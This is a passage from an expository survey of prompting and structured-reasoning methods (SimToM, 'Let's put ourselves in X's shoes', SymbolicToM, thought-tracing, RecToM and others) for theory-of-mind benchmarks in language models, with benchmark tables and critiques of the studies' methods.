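SimToM suits stories in which something changes without a character knowing. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to work also for ordinary conversations and for mental states other than belief. It uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. The reply begins "Let's put ourselves in Ana's shoes", with the name of whichever character the question is about.

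They tested it on ToMATO and the English part of ToMBench, using questions with four options, so chance is 25%. For comparison, they opened other replies with "Let's think step-by-step." Only the opening sentence differs, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than SimToM's. These are the first-order scores for Llama 3 70B, the largest model they could prefill:

| Mental state | ToMATO, direct answer | ToMATO, step by step | ToMATO, shoes | ToMBench, direct answer | ToMBench, step by step | ToMBench, shoes |
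|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 81.7% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 73.6% | 71.1% | 80.5% |
| Intention | 85.3% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| Desire | 85.9% | 84.2% | 87.4% | 58.5% | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Emotion | 80.5% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 65.8% | 73.0% |
| Knowledge | 73.5% | 73.4% | 76.7% | 45.9% | 49.0% | 47.9% |

The other two models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across all three, the shoes opening beat the step-by-step opening in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, test and mental state. It beat direct answers in 28, and both exceptions were questions about desires on ToMBench. The gains over direct answers were often small. Llama 3 70B's average on ToMATO rose from 81.4% to 83.1%, but Llama 3 8B's rose from 54.9% to 67.5%. With the 70B model, the shoes opening beat the step-by-step opening partly because step-by-step reasoning usually lowered the model's scores.

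OpenAI's models don't allow prefilling, so Shinoda and colleagues could only put the shoes sentence in the prompt, where it didn't help. On ToMATO, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59.3% with the sentence, 60.5% when answering directly and 73.7% with the step-by-step instruction. The corresponding scores for GPT-4o mini were 77.4%, 77.7% and 50.5%.

The position of a sentence can matter more than its wording. Llama 3 8B scored 64.0% on ToMATO when "Let's think step-by-step" opened its reply, but 25.6% when the sentence came at the end of the prompt. The prompt also required a strict answer format, so the model may often have failed to give an answer that counted as valid.

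The same problem may affect Shinoda and colleagues' test of whether the name matters. Changing the opening to "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes" cut Llama 3 8B's ToMATO score from 62.8% to 29.4%, and "in shoes of others" cut it to 16.2%. They think the name is necessary to guide the reasoning. But 16.2% is well below chance, which suggests missing or unusable answers, so the test is weak evidence about reasoning.

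### Length and faithfulness

The shoes opening's higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from longer reasoning. On ToMATO, Llama 3 8B's reasoning averaged 173 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the shoes opening and 168 with the step-by-step opening. On ToMBench, the shoes opening led to shorter reasoning, at 125 tokens compared with 135, but higher accuracy.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was more faithful, meaning that the answer depended more closely on the written steps. They used GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of replies, one from each opening, on questions that both had answered correctly. For Llama 3 8B on ToMATO, the shoes reply won 18.2% of pairs, the step-by-step reply won 14.3%, and the rest were ties. Question types where the shoes reply won more often also tended to show larger gains in accuracy. Llama 3 70B doesn't fit this explanation well. On ToMBench, its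 shoes replies won 9.5% of comparisons and lost 12.5%, although they were almost seven points more accurate overall.

A more basic problem is that the judge didn't measure faithfulness. It was told to consider truthfulness, solve the question itself, and then look for mistakes in both replies. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a true justification for it, and this judge would approve. Testing faithfulness requires changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes too, which the study did not do.

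A preprint by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) includes two sample replies to the same question. Ethan's restaurant is in trouble, but when his friend Liam asks if he is okay, he says everything is fine. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at that moment. The step-by-step reply cites a remark that Liam makes only afterwards. The reply that takes Ethan's point of view avoids that mistake and focuses on his wish to brush off Liam's concern, but it then claims that Ethan thinks Liam might hesitate to get involved. Nothing Liam has said suggests this, and the idea appears in the answer option that the model chose.

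### Stories in which nothing moves, and nested beliefs

SimToM has little to remove when a story has no event hidden from the character. Jeon and Lee found that GPT-3.5-Turbo with SimToM scored 63.4% on ToMBench's questions about intentions and 58.6% on those about desires, compared with 63.5% and 59.8% with step-by-step prompting. On OpenToM's questions about feelings, its F1 score was 0.416 with SimToM and 0.468 with step-by-step prompting.

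Sometimes the model has to add information instead. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a test built on everyday writing. One was about why a blogger's romantic interest hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that schoolwork might be the reason. In other cases it made things up, once inventing an entire premise.

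Starting the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in [the character's] shoes" removes nothing from the text, so it can't delete a needed fact, but every misleading one remains. Shinoda and colleagues didn't test this opening on ToMi, BigToM or FANToM, so it's unclear whether it helps with events hidden from the character.

Nested beliefs are difficult for both methods. Suppose again that Ana secretly sees Ben move the keys, and the question is where Ben thinks she will look. Filtering the story for Ben removes Ana's glimpse through the window but keeps the move, because Ben made it. The model still has to work out that, as far as Ben knows, Ana didn't see the move, which is an ordinary false-belief problem.

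On ToMi's second-order questions, GPT-4's score fell from 85.5% to 80.5% for false beliefs but rose from 39% to 71% for true ones. On Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions, Jeon and Lee found that SimToM changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores by less than a point. A possible remedy is to take each person's perspective in turn, as Decompose-ToM does. In Jeon and Lee's tests, Decompose-ToM scored 69.5% on ToMi with GPT-3.5-Turbo, below SimToM's 72.6%, perhaps because each extra step can lose information needed for the answer.

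The evidence on the shoes opening and nested mental states comes from ToMATO, where a false belief means that one speaker is wrong about what the other thinks, wants or feels. On false-belief questions, the shoes opening nearly loses its lead over the step-by-step opening. Llama 3 70B scored 67.0% with the shoes opening and 65.9% with the step-by-step one, Mistral 7B scored 50.5% and 49.4%, and Llama 3 8B scored 50.6% and 51.2%. Shinoda and colleagues say that their method helps more with false beliefs than with true ones. Compared with direct answers, Mistral did gain more on false beliefs, but both Llama models gained about equally on true and false beliefs.

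## Steps that keep a record of each person's beliefs

SimToM edits the story for one person and then answers one question. Other methods keep a record of what each person believes, update it as the story goes on, and answer questions from it. These records can greatly improve accuracy on nested beliefs, which SimToM handled poorly with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also make it harder to tell how much of the reasoning the language model does, because researchers designed the record and often the rules for updating it.

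### A graph for each person

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced SymbolicToM in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. SymbolicToM keeps one graph for what Ana believes, another for what Ben believes, another for what Ben thinks Ana believes, and so on. Each graph is a set of links such as "keys, in, drawer", and the program stores each link with the sentence it came from. Another graph records where everything really is.

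The program reads the story one sentence at a time. For "Ben moves the keys to the basket", it does the following:

1. A language model writes the resulting state, "The keys are in the basket", and a second tool turns this into a link.
2. The program looks for witnesses, meaning anyone connected to the new link in the graph of the real world. In practice, these are the people in the room.
3. It adds the link to a graph only if everyone in that graph's chain of people is a witness, and removes any older link that contradicts the new one.

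Suppose Ben is in the kitchen from the start. He and Ana both see her put the keys in the drawer, so every graph shows the keys there. Only Ben sees the move, so his own graph changes, but the graph of what he thinks Ana believes does not. To find out where Ben thinks Ana will look, the program collects the sentences stored with the links in that unchanged graph and asks a language model "Where are the keys?", a question that no longer mentions anyone's beliefs.

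The table shows accuracy on ToMi with direct answers and with SymbolicToM.

| Question | Davinci, direct | Davinci, SymbolicToM | GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct | GPT-3.5-Turbo, SymbolicToM | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, true belief | 75% | 96% | 76% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| First-order, false belief | 25% | 96% | 66% | 95% | 73% | 94% |
| Second-order, true belief | 14% | 93% | 2% | 99% | 36% | 98% |
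| Second-order, false belief | 26% | 90% | 9% | 87% | 64% | 89% |

SimToM often raised false-belief scores while lowering true-belief ones, but SymbolicToM raised both for all three models. Some of the gains are less impressive than they look because GPT-3.5-Turbo's starting scores of 2% and 9% probably reflect refusals to answer. On similar stories, it often replied that the text didn't contain the answer.

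Sclar and colleagues also wrote stories with new structures, such as three active characters or an object that moves several times. A small GPT-3 model they had trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original test but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the three new sets. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 100% on all three. SymbolicToM also raised GPT-4's score on third-order questions from 26% to 100%, although the graphs covered only two levels of belief. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the second-order graphs had already removed most of the misleading sentences.

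But the new stories used the same kinds of sentences as ToMi. When Sclar and colleagues reworded the sentences, SymbolicToM still helped but was clearly less accurate, because the tools missed more contradictions and extracted more wrong links.

The rule for finding witnesses is also crude. Sclar and colleagues point out that being in the USA doesn't make someone a witness to everything that happens there. In Ana's story, if she watches the move through the window, the program won't count her as a witness, because she is outside. As Sclar and colleagues describe it, the rule also lets anyone who enters a room learn everything the graph connects to it, so Ana would learn that the keys are in the basket the moment she came back, even if the basket had a lid. Chen and colleagues add that a graph may lose past information, so it can't answer a question about everywhere someone thought an object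 was during the story.

### Perception, belief, desire, action

A record can also be a short list of inferences in a fixed order. In *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024) chose the order according to the question. To predict an action, the model infers what the person perceived, then what they believe, then what they want, and finally what they will do. To infer a belief from an action, it first states the person's desire and action. Each inference has its own prompt, which includes the relevant earlier answers and "constraints", such as the rule that a person's action depends on their belief and desire.

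One BigToM story is about Luka, a gardener who wants to water some plants. The sky is cloudy and he assumes it will rain, but the clouds blow away without him noticing. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that Luka hadn't noticed the change, but concluded that he would fetch a watering can because no rain was coming. With the fixed chain, it wrote that he still believed it might rain, and correctly predicted that he would wait.

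The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on BigToM. The model gets credit only if it answers both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly. The last column shows the chain's score without its most useful step.

| What the model infers | Step by step | SimToM | Fixed chain | Chain with one step removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what someone saw | 85.0% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 87.0% (no perception) |
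| Action, from what someone saw | 32.0% | 48.0% | 69.5% | 51.0% (no belief) |
| Belief, from what someone did | 47.5% | 41.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% (no action) |

GPT-4 gained less, rising from 85.5% to 96.0% on actions and from 41.0% to 51.0% on the backward questions in the last row.

The action step only repeats what the story already says the person did, yet leaving it out causes the 17-point drop in the last row. This fits the release reading, in which the model already has the ability.

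The constraints seem more like reasoning supplied to the model. One constraint for FANToM's conversations is that anyone absent when a fact comes up does not perceive it, which is almost the rule that determines the right answers. GPT-4's score on multiple-choice belief questions about the short conversations rose from 74.5% with step-by-step prompting to 89.4% with the chain. Lin and colleagues found that removing the constraints lowered accuracy on BigToM, but they didn't test this on FANToM, where the constraint gives away more of the answer.

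### Several guesses about one person

A single chain commits the model to one account of what someone is thinking, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Thought-tracing, a method from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, keeps four accounts at once. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. In thought-tracing the guesses are ordinary sentences, and a language model both writes and scores them:

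1. Separate what the person does from the rest of the story, and have the model write what the person perceived at each point.
2. Have the model propose four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, with equal weights.
3. At the next point in the story, have it extend each hypothesis to take account of what has happened.
4. If the person acts, ask the model how likely that action would be under each hypothesis. It chooses from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program turns its choices into weights.
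5. If too much of the weight is on one hypothesis, draw four new ones at random from the old set in proportion to their weights, and paraphrase them if they are too similar.
6. Summarise the weighted hypotheses for each point in the story, and insert the summaries into the text.

The weight of hypothesis *i* is

$$w_i = \frac{p(a \mid h_i, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} p(a \mid h_j, c)}$$

where *a* is the action, *h* is a hypothesis and *c* is the context, meaning the story so far and what the person has perceived. A hypothesis gains weight if it makes the action more likely than its rivals do.

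Suppose Ana comes back to the kitchen and opens the drawer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of opening the drawer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She wants her keys and thinks they are in the drawer | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| She wants her keys and thinks they are in the basket | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| She wants a glass of water | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| She has come back to talk to Ben | 0.1 | 0.083 |

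The likelihoods add up to 1.2, so the first weight is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The program decides whether to redraw by checking the effective sample size, usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 1.7, as if there were fewer than two hypotheses left. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 2, so the program redraws. On average, three of the four new hypotheses will be copies of the first one. The fourth might be the glass-of-water hypothesis. Ana now finds the drawer empty, and the model extends all four hypotheses accordingly. If she then asks Ben where her keys are, the glass-of-water hypothesis loses most of its weight.

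The tracing model isn't given the test question. A model answers the question afterwards, using the annotated story. Unlike Lin and colleagues' chains, the trace therefore can't be tailored to a particular question.

Kim and colleagues used four test sets. ParaphrasedToMi is Sclar and colleagues' reworded version of ToMi, and MMToM-QA describes someone searching a home for an object and asks what they believe or want. The BigToM questions were ones on which more than 90% of human raters agreed. On FANToM, a model had to answer every question about a stretch of conversation correctly to get credit. These are GPT-4o's scores:

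| Test | Direct answer | Step by step | Thought-tracing | Thought-tracing, then step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| BigToM | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| FANToM | 11.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.7% |
| MMToM-QA | 56.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |

The 56.0% score for step-by-step reasoning on MMToM-QA looks like an error. Kim and colleagues report that the same model scored 82.3% on the belief questions and 56.1% on the goal questions, which would average about 69% if there were equally many of each. If those two scores are right, thought-tracing had no advantage on MMToM-QA.

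Kim and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that thought-tracing improved every model on every test. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47% to 44% on MMToM-QA with the trace alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at 98% on BigToM. On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o's false-belief score rose from 38.5% to 84.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B improved on both scores.

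Most of the benefit seems to come from writing down what the person perceived. When Kim and colleagues removed that step, all three models they tried fell to within about a point of their direct-answer scores on ParaphrasedToMi. Giving the hypotheses equal weights lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points. This somewhat understates the value of the weighting, since ToMi's characters rarely do anything that reveals what they believe. But even on MMToM-QA, where people's searches are evidence of their beliefs, equal weights lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4 points and Llama's by 2, though Gemini's fell by 9.

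The models were especially bad at inferring goals. When someone kept seeing an object but left it alone and went on searching, the models often concluded that the person wanted it. With thought-tracing, GPT-4o got only 37.8% of the goal questions right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### One perspective inside another

In June 2026, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, introduced RecToM, which builds nested beliefs one person at a time. A language model first lists the facts that each event makes true or false, and a program uses the list to work out the full state of the world after every event. For a question about what Ben thinks Ana believes, RecToM then does the following:

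1. Start from the full record and hide everything that Ben couldn't observe.
2. Fill each gap with Ben's most recent belief, changed only by events he did observe.
3. Treat the result as if it were the whole story, and repeat both steps for Ana.
4. Ask where the keys are in the final version.

Suppose that Ana secretly watches through the window as Ben moves the keys from the drawer to the basket. Ben's version of events includes the move but not Ana at the window. In that version she sees nothing after leaving, so Ben thinks she still believes the keys are in the drawer. If RecToM builds Ana's perspective directly from the full record, she believes they are in the basket. Both answers are right, provided that someone has given the method a rule about what people can see through windows.

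Hi-ToM, with its lies and up to four nested beliefs, is a demanding test of this procedure. Lei and colleagues used 80 questions for each order of belief. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

| Order of belief | Step by step | SymbolicToM | SimToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the real location) | 100% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| First | 88.8% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Second | 60.0% | 67.5% | 88.8% | 100% |
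| Third | 68.8% | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Fourth | 71.3% | 48.8% | 80.0% | 100% |

RecToM also scored 100% with Qwen3.5-27B, 99.5% with Gemma 4 and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. SymbolicToM did worse overall than plain step-by-step reasoning with both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. Lei and colleagues attribute this to Hi-ToM's conversations, which SymbolicToM handled badly. ToMi's stories have no conversations, so SymbolicToM's success on them didn't carry over to Hi-ToM, even though both benchmarks use template-written stories about moved objects.

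The improvements were smaller on less mechanical tests. On FANToM's belief questions, GPT-5.4 rose from 88.0% with step-by-step reasoning to 97.5% with RecToM, and Gemma 4 rose from 68.8% to 86.1%. On BigToM, GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve and went from 99.0% to 99.5%. RecToM also used far more tokens. With GPT-5.4, it used about 6,600 per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for step-by-step reasoning.

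Lei and colleagues prove that their construction obeys KD45, a standard logic of belief. Among other things, this means that nobody in the record can believe both a statement and its opposite, and that building the same person's perspective twice gives the same result as building it once. The proof starts from a given record, so it doesn't rule out wrong judgements about who saw what. In one BigToM story, Leonardo doesn't notice a branch falling from a tree. The model marked the fall as something he could observe, so RecToM derived the wrong belief even though its reasoning from the record was correct.

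### Who is doing the reasoning?

One objection to these methods is that they solve the hard part of the problem for the model. This is clearly true of SymbolicToM. Its program determines who witnessed each event and selects the graph needed to answer the question, so the model only has to give an object's location. Its scores are good evidence that the whole system works, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can reason about beliefs.

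The objection is weaker for thought-tracing, where the model itself infers what people perceived and has no question to work towards. But Kim and colleagues tailored some of the preparation, writing a program by hand to pick out people's actions in FANToM and MMToM-QA.

RecToM is in between. When Lei and colleagues had the language model update the record instead of the program, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any test, so the models can do the program's job themselves. Removing the explicit states and keeping only a list of observed events lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on Hi-ToM by 7 points, to 93%, which was still higher than SimToM's.

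But the prompts still supply rules for deciding who observes what. Under these rules, for instance, only the speaker and listener know about a private conversation, and everyone knows when someone enters or leaves a room. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that RecToM depends on the task description for such rules. They don't report how well ordinary step-by-step reasoning does with the same rules in the prompt. That comparison would have been useful, because adding SimToM's three rules to a step-by-step prompt nearly closed the gap on ToMi's false-belief questions.

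In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build any system they liked around a weaker one, using 5% of the questions from four test sets to check their work. The best system raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 49% to 91% on BigToM, Hi-ToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, a test about several people's beliefs and goals. The gains came mainly from moving reasoning into ordinary code, handling each test set differently and enforcing the answer format, and less from getting the weaker model to reason for longer. The strong models found they could turn BigToM into a set of rules. Qian and colleagues think the gains on the other three tests came from genuinely easing the weaker model's workload. In both cases, a system can score highly without much theory of mind in the model at its centre.

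### What the tests require

If ordinary code can answer many of these questions, the tests may not require much reasoning about minds. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate parsing the story into a list of events, tracking how those events change the state of the world, and inferring what people believe or want. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a model translates the story into a formal language with seven actions, such as moving, opening and telling. A program carries out the actions, skipping impossible ones, and gives the resulting sequence of states to the model, which answers the question.

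| What GPT-4o had to work with | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A formal list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The events and the states computed by the program | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| The same, with rules written by GPT-4o | 74.9% | 78.9% |

People score 82.5% on MMToM-QA and 93.5% on MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that errors on these tests come mostly from poor parsing and state tracking, and that only a small gap comes from reasoning about beliefs.

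PDDL-Mind's numbers are convincing, but its conclusion that the tests need little theory of mind depends on what counts as theory of mind. Its states include who has seen each object and who has heard each remark, and working out what someone has seen or heard is a large part of any false-belief test. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that the program does much of the theory-of-mind reasoning.

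The last row of the table is relevant to the objection about supplied rules, because there GPT-4o had to write the rules for how actions change the world. It still did far better than with step-by-step reasoning. The hand-written rules account for about half of the total gain on MMToM-QA but only about a fifth on MuMA-ToM. However, people still chose the overall approach and told the model to write such rules.

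Yi and colleagues also examined 40 of the full system's errors. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them, but in the other 27 it was right and the model still drew the wrong conclusion. In one of these, GPT-4o concluded that Karen was looking for chips, even though she had opened a microwave, seen some chips and left them there. Kim and colleagues found the same mistake with thought-tracing, so an accurate record of what someone saw doesn't seem to be enough for inferring what they want.

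### Beyond tidy stories

Even in simple stories, the official answers can depend on ignoring everyday knowledge. In one ToMi story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and then goes to the kitchen. Oliver, still in the yard, moves the object to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues put the story to 20 people and found that 80% agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. Only 20% agreed when Oliver moved an apple to the pantry, because pantries are usually near kitchens and Ethan would probably have seen him. Sclar and colleagues fixed this by adding sentences that specify which room each container is in. Ordinary stories don't include such sentences. A program that follows ToMi's rules could outscore people because it ignores where pantries usually are.

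A record also seems to help less when the model has to keep it without a purpose-built program. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compares several structured prompts, including one based on SymbolicToM, across three models and four test sets. The SymbolicToM prompt was the best of these prompts in only two of the twelve combinations, both with Llama 3.1 8B. It raised that model's score from 41.4% to 47.5% on Hi-ToM and from 42.5% to 48.8% on OpenToM. The same model did better when shown a few solved questions about related stories, scoring 60.3% and 56.4%.

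*OmniToM* (2026) tests the record of beliefs instead of the final answer. Models have to list the relevant beliefs of everyone in a story and then label each one, for example by whether it is true and who has access to the information. They had particular trouble working out who knew what, which is also the step whose removal hurt thought-tracing most.

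## Steps about emotions, intentions and social roles

What someone saw largely determines what they believe, but it has much less bearing on what they feel or want, as GPT-4o's mistake about Karen and the chips illustrates. A written step might help by stating the link between the events and the feeling or purpose. It might also mislead, because no simple rule identifies that link and people often disagree about the right answer.

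### From an event to a feeling

Psychologists say that events lead to emotions through appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event in light of what they wanted, expected and believed. Suppose Amy, a school student, gets into a private college but not the local state college. She will be disappointed if she wanted the state college and happy if she wanted the private one. Her emotions also depend on how much control she thinks she had. If she thinks her own application caused the rejection, she might feel regret or frustration.

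In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) used stories with an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion, and tested whether models could infer any one of these four items from the other three. In half of the stories, the appraisals are whether the outcome matches the person's goal and whether they felt in control of it. In the other half, they are whether the person considered the outcome safe and whether they expected it. For example, a model might be told that Amy got into the state college, thought she could influence the decision and was joyful, and then have to infer which college she wanted.

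The test has 1,280 questions, but they come from only 20 background stories. Half of the questions include a computer-generated face showing the person's expression.

Gandhi and colleagues collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question, and treated the majority's choice as correct. They had first labeled the emotions using appraisal theory, but people often disagreed with those labels. In the safety stories, the emotion labels matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time, while the average person matched it 69% of the time.

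Step-by-step prompting raised agreement with the majority by 6.9 points on average across GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gain depended on the model and on which item was hidden. Gandhi and colleagues plot most of the comparisons as charts, but they print these scores, some of them from an earlier version of the paper that used Claude 3 Opus:

| Hidden item | Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Average person |
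|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | GPT-4 | 71.1% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Goal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Goal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 79.7% | 86.1% |
| Goal | Claude 3 Opus | 71.4% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Emotion, safety stories | Claude 3 Opus | 76.8% | 78.8% | 69.4% |

Random guessing would score 50% on goals and 25% on emotions. For outcomes in the safety stories, Claude 3 Opus scored 89% with step-by-step reasoning and the average person scored 76%, but this comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning helped. Models had more trouble working out whether someone had considered an outcome safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61% on these questions, and the average person scored 70%.

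The large gains on goals make sense because the answer follows from two short inferences. Amy is joyful, so she got what she wanted. She got into the state college, so that is what she wanted. This is close to the symbolic work that step-by-step reasoning tends to help with. Choosing between "frustrated" and "disappointed" is different, because a model can correctly write that the outcome was bad and still choose a different word than most people would. Goals in MMToM-QA were much harder for models to infer, probably because the clues came from how someone searched a home rather than from a stated emotion.

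In one of GPT-4's responses, an appraisal is the middle step. The model had to infer from a picture of Amy's face whether she had got into Harvard or Stanford. It wrote that she wanted Stanford and disliked Harvard, and that her expression showed disappointment or sadness. It concluded that the outcome was probably not the one she wanted and correctly chose Harvard.

Gandhi and colleagues call Claude 3 Opus "superhuman" at inferring emotions in the safety stories. This claim is narrow because the test gives marks for predicting the most common answer, so a person with an unusual but reasonable view of someone's feelings scores lower.

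### Newer models and other tests

Gains as large as those on goals are unusual. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without step-by-step prompting on several social tests. EmoBench covers emotional understanding, MotiveBench covers people's motives, and the last two columns give results for ToMBench's questions about intentions.

| Model | EmoBench, direct | EmoBench, step by step | MotiveBench, direct | MotiveBench, step by step | Intentions, direct | Intentions, step by step |
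|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.4% | 72.3% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 for intentions) | 80.3% | 78.8% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4o for MotiveBench) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 93.0% | 89.8% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 83.2% |

The instruction helped the OpenAI models little and often lowered their scores. o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, so they may do some reasoning before giving even a "direct" answer.

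Llama 3.1's 18-point gain on intentions may be weaker evidence for written steps than its size suggests, because the model's starting score is suspiciously low. The older Llama 3 70B got about 80% on ToMBench's intention questions with direct answers in Shinoda and colleagues' tests. Some of Llama 3.1's gain may therefore come from overcoming a problem with the original prompt or answer format.

Results from other kinds of social material are similarly mixed:

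- In group conversations, *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) finds no consistent benefit from step-by-step prompting for any type of mental state. In one failure, GPT-4o analysed each stage of the interaction in detail but didn't compare the situation before and after a change, much like the models tested on DynToM.
- On videos of social situations, *Social Genome* (2025) finds no substantial benefit except for GPT-4o, which did 6% to 8% better with written reasoning once it had several worked examples.
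- On judgements about robots' behaviour, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) finds that "Let's think step by step" lowered the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's by between 0.12 and 0.24. A stricter instruction to give reasons first still left it 0.15 lower.

Some questions about purpose also have debatable answers. In one question from ToMBench-Hard, a more difficult test by Wu and colleagues, Jack comes off a running track soaked in sweat, and Mia tells Zoe that he is "swimming in the ocean". Two of the answer options are that Mia is joking to exaggerate how sweaty Jack is and that she is joking to make Zoe laugh. Only the first counts as correct, but a careful reasoner could defend either. A lower score after reasoning therefore doesn't always mean the reasoning was bad.

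### What a speaker is trying to convey

*Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the earliest and best-controlled experiments in this area. It tested whether identifying a speaker's purpose helps a model understand metaphors. For "A bagpipe is a newborn baby", the model had to choose the best of four paraphrases: a bagpipe is loud (4 points), delicate (3), a musical instrument (2) or quiet (1). Random guessing would average 2.5 points.

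Every prompt began with ten solved metaphors. In one version, each solution stated the question the speaker was addressing, such as "How does a bagpipe sound?", then compared the two things in the metaphor and chose a paraphrase. The model then wrote its own steps for a new metaphor. Other versions used the same ten metaphors but changed the text before each answer. The table shows average scores on 150 new metaphors for two GPT-3 models, the smaller Curie and the larger DaVinci, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

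| What the worked examples included | Curie | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 2.49 (2.31–2.68) | 3.71 (3.60–3.81) |
| A true but irrelevant statement | 2.55 (2.34–2.74) | 3.58 (3.45–3.71) |
| The metaphor's subject and object | 2.63 (2.42–2.84) | 3.84 (3.76–3.92) |
| The property the two things share | 2.72 (2.54–2.91) | 3.68 (3.55–3.79) |
| The question the speaker is addressing | 2.76 (2.57–2.94) | 3.74 (3.64–3.84) |

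The irrelevant statements test whether writing any text before the answer helps. For the bagpipe metaphor, the statement might be that bagpipes originated in Scotland. These statements raised Curie's score by only 0.06 points, while naming the speaker's question raised it by 0.27. They lowered DaVinci's score.

That pattern suggests that the content of a step matters, but the evidence for Curie is weak. Its confidence interval when it named the speaker's question overlaps with its interval when it gave only answers. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so the direct comparison by Prystawski and colleagues is more informative. In that comparison, Curie did better when it named the question, but the interval for the effect ran from −0.02 to 0.84 on the regression's scale, which just includes zero. Curie scored significantly above chance when it named the question and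 not when it gave only answers, but this doesn't establish that naming the question worked better.

DaVinci had little room to improve, and naming the speaker's question added only 0.03 points. It did best when the examples identified only the subject and object. The interval for that score doesn't overlap with the one for irrelevant statements, which is the clearest evidence in the experiment that content matters. But the helpful content concerned the structure of the sentence rather than the speaker's mind. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that DaVinci sometimes had trouble with a metaphor's syntax. Curie's score for the same kind of step is less reliable because it leaves out 47 responses with no usable answer.

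A useful step didn't always lead to the right answer either. Given "Love is a flower", Curie wrote that a flower is beautiful, then chose "Love is an emotion" over "Love is beautiful and grows".

### Labels for a writer's feelings and intentions

Replying to someone in a way that takes account of their feelings is much harder than choosing from four options. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-Like Reasoning?*, Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied open-ended replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 7B wrote five replies to each post. The models did this first with only the post, then with added labels for the poster's intention, emotion and overall sentiment.

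Small classifiers, rather than human annotators or the models under test, supplied the labels. One classifier, trained on Reddit text, chose the most likely of 28 emotions. Another chose from 150 intentions designed for dialogue systems that carry out tasks. These intentions seem a poor fit for someone defending an opinion. When a post matched none of them, the program instead used the words that had most influenced the classifier.

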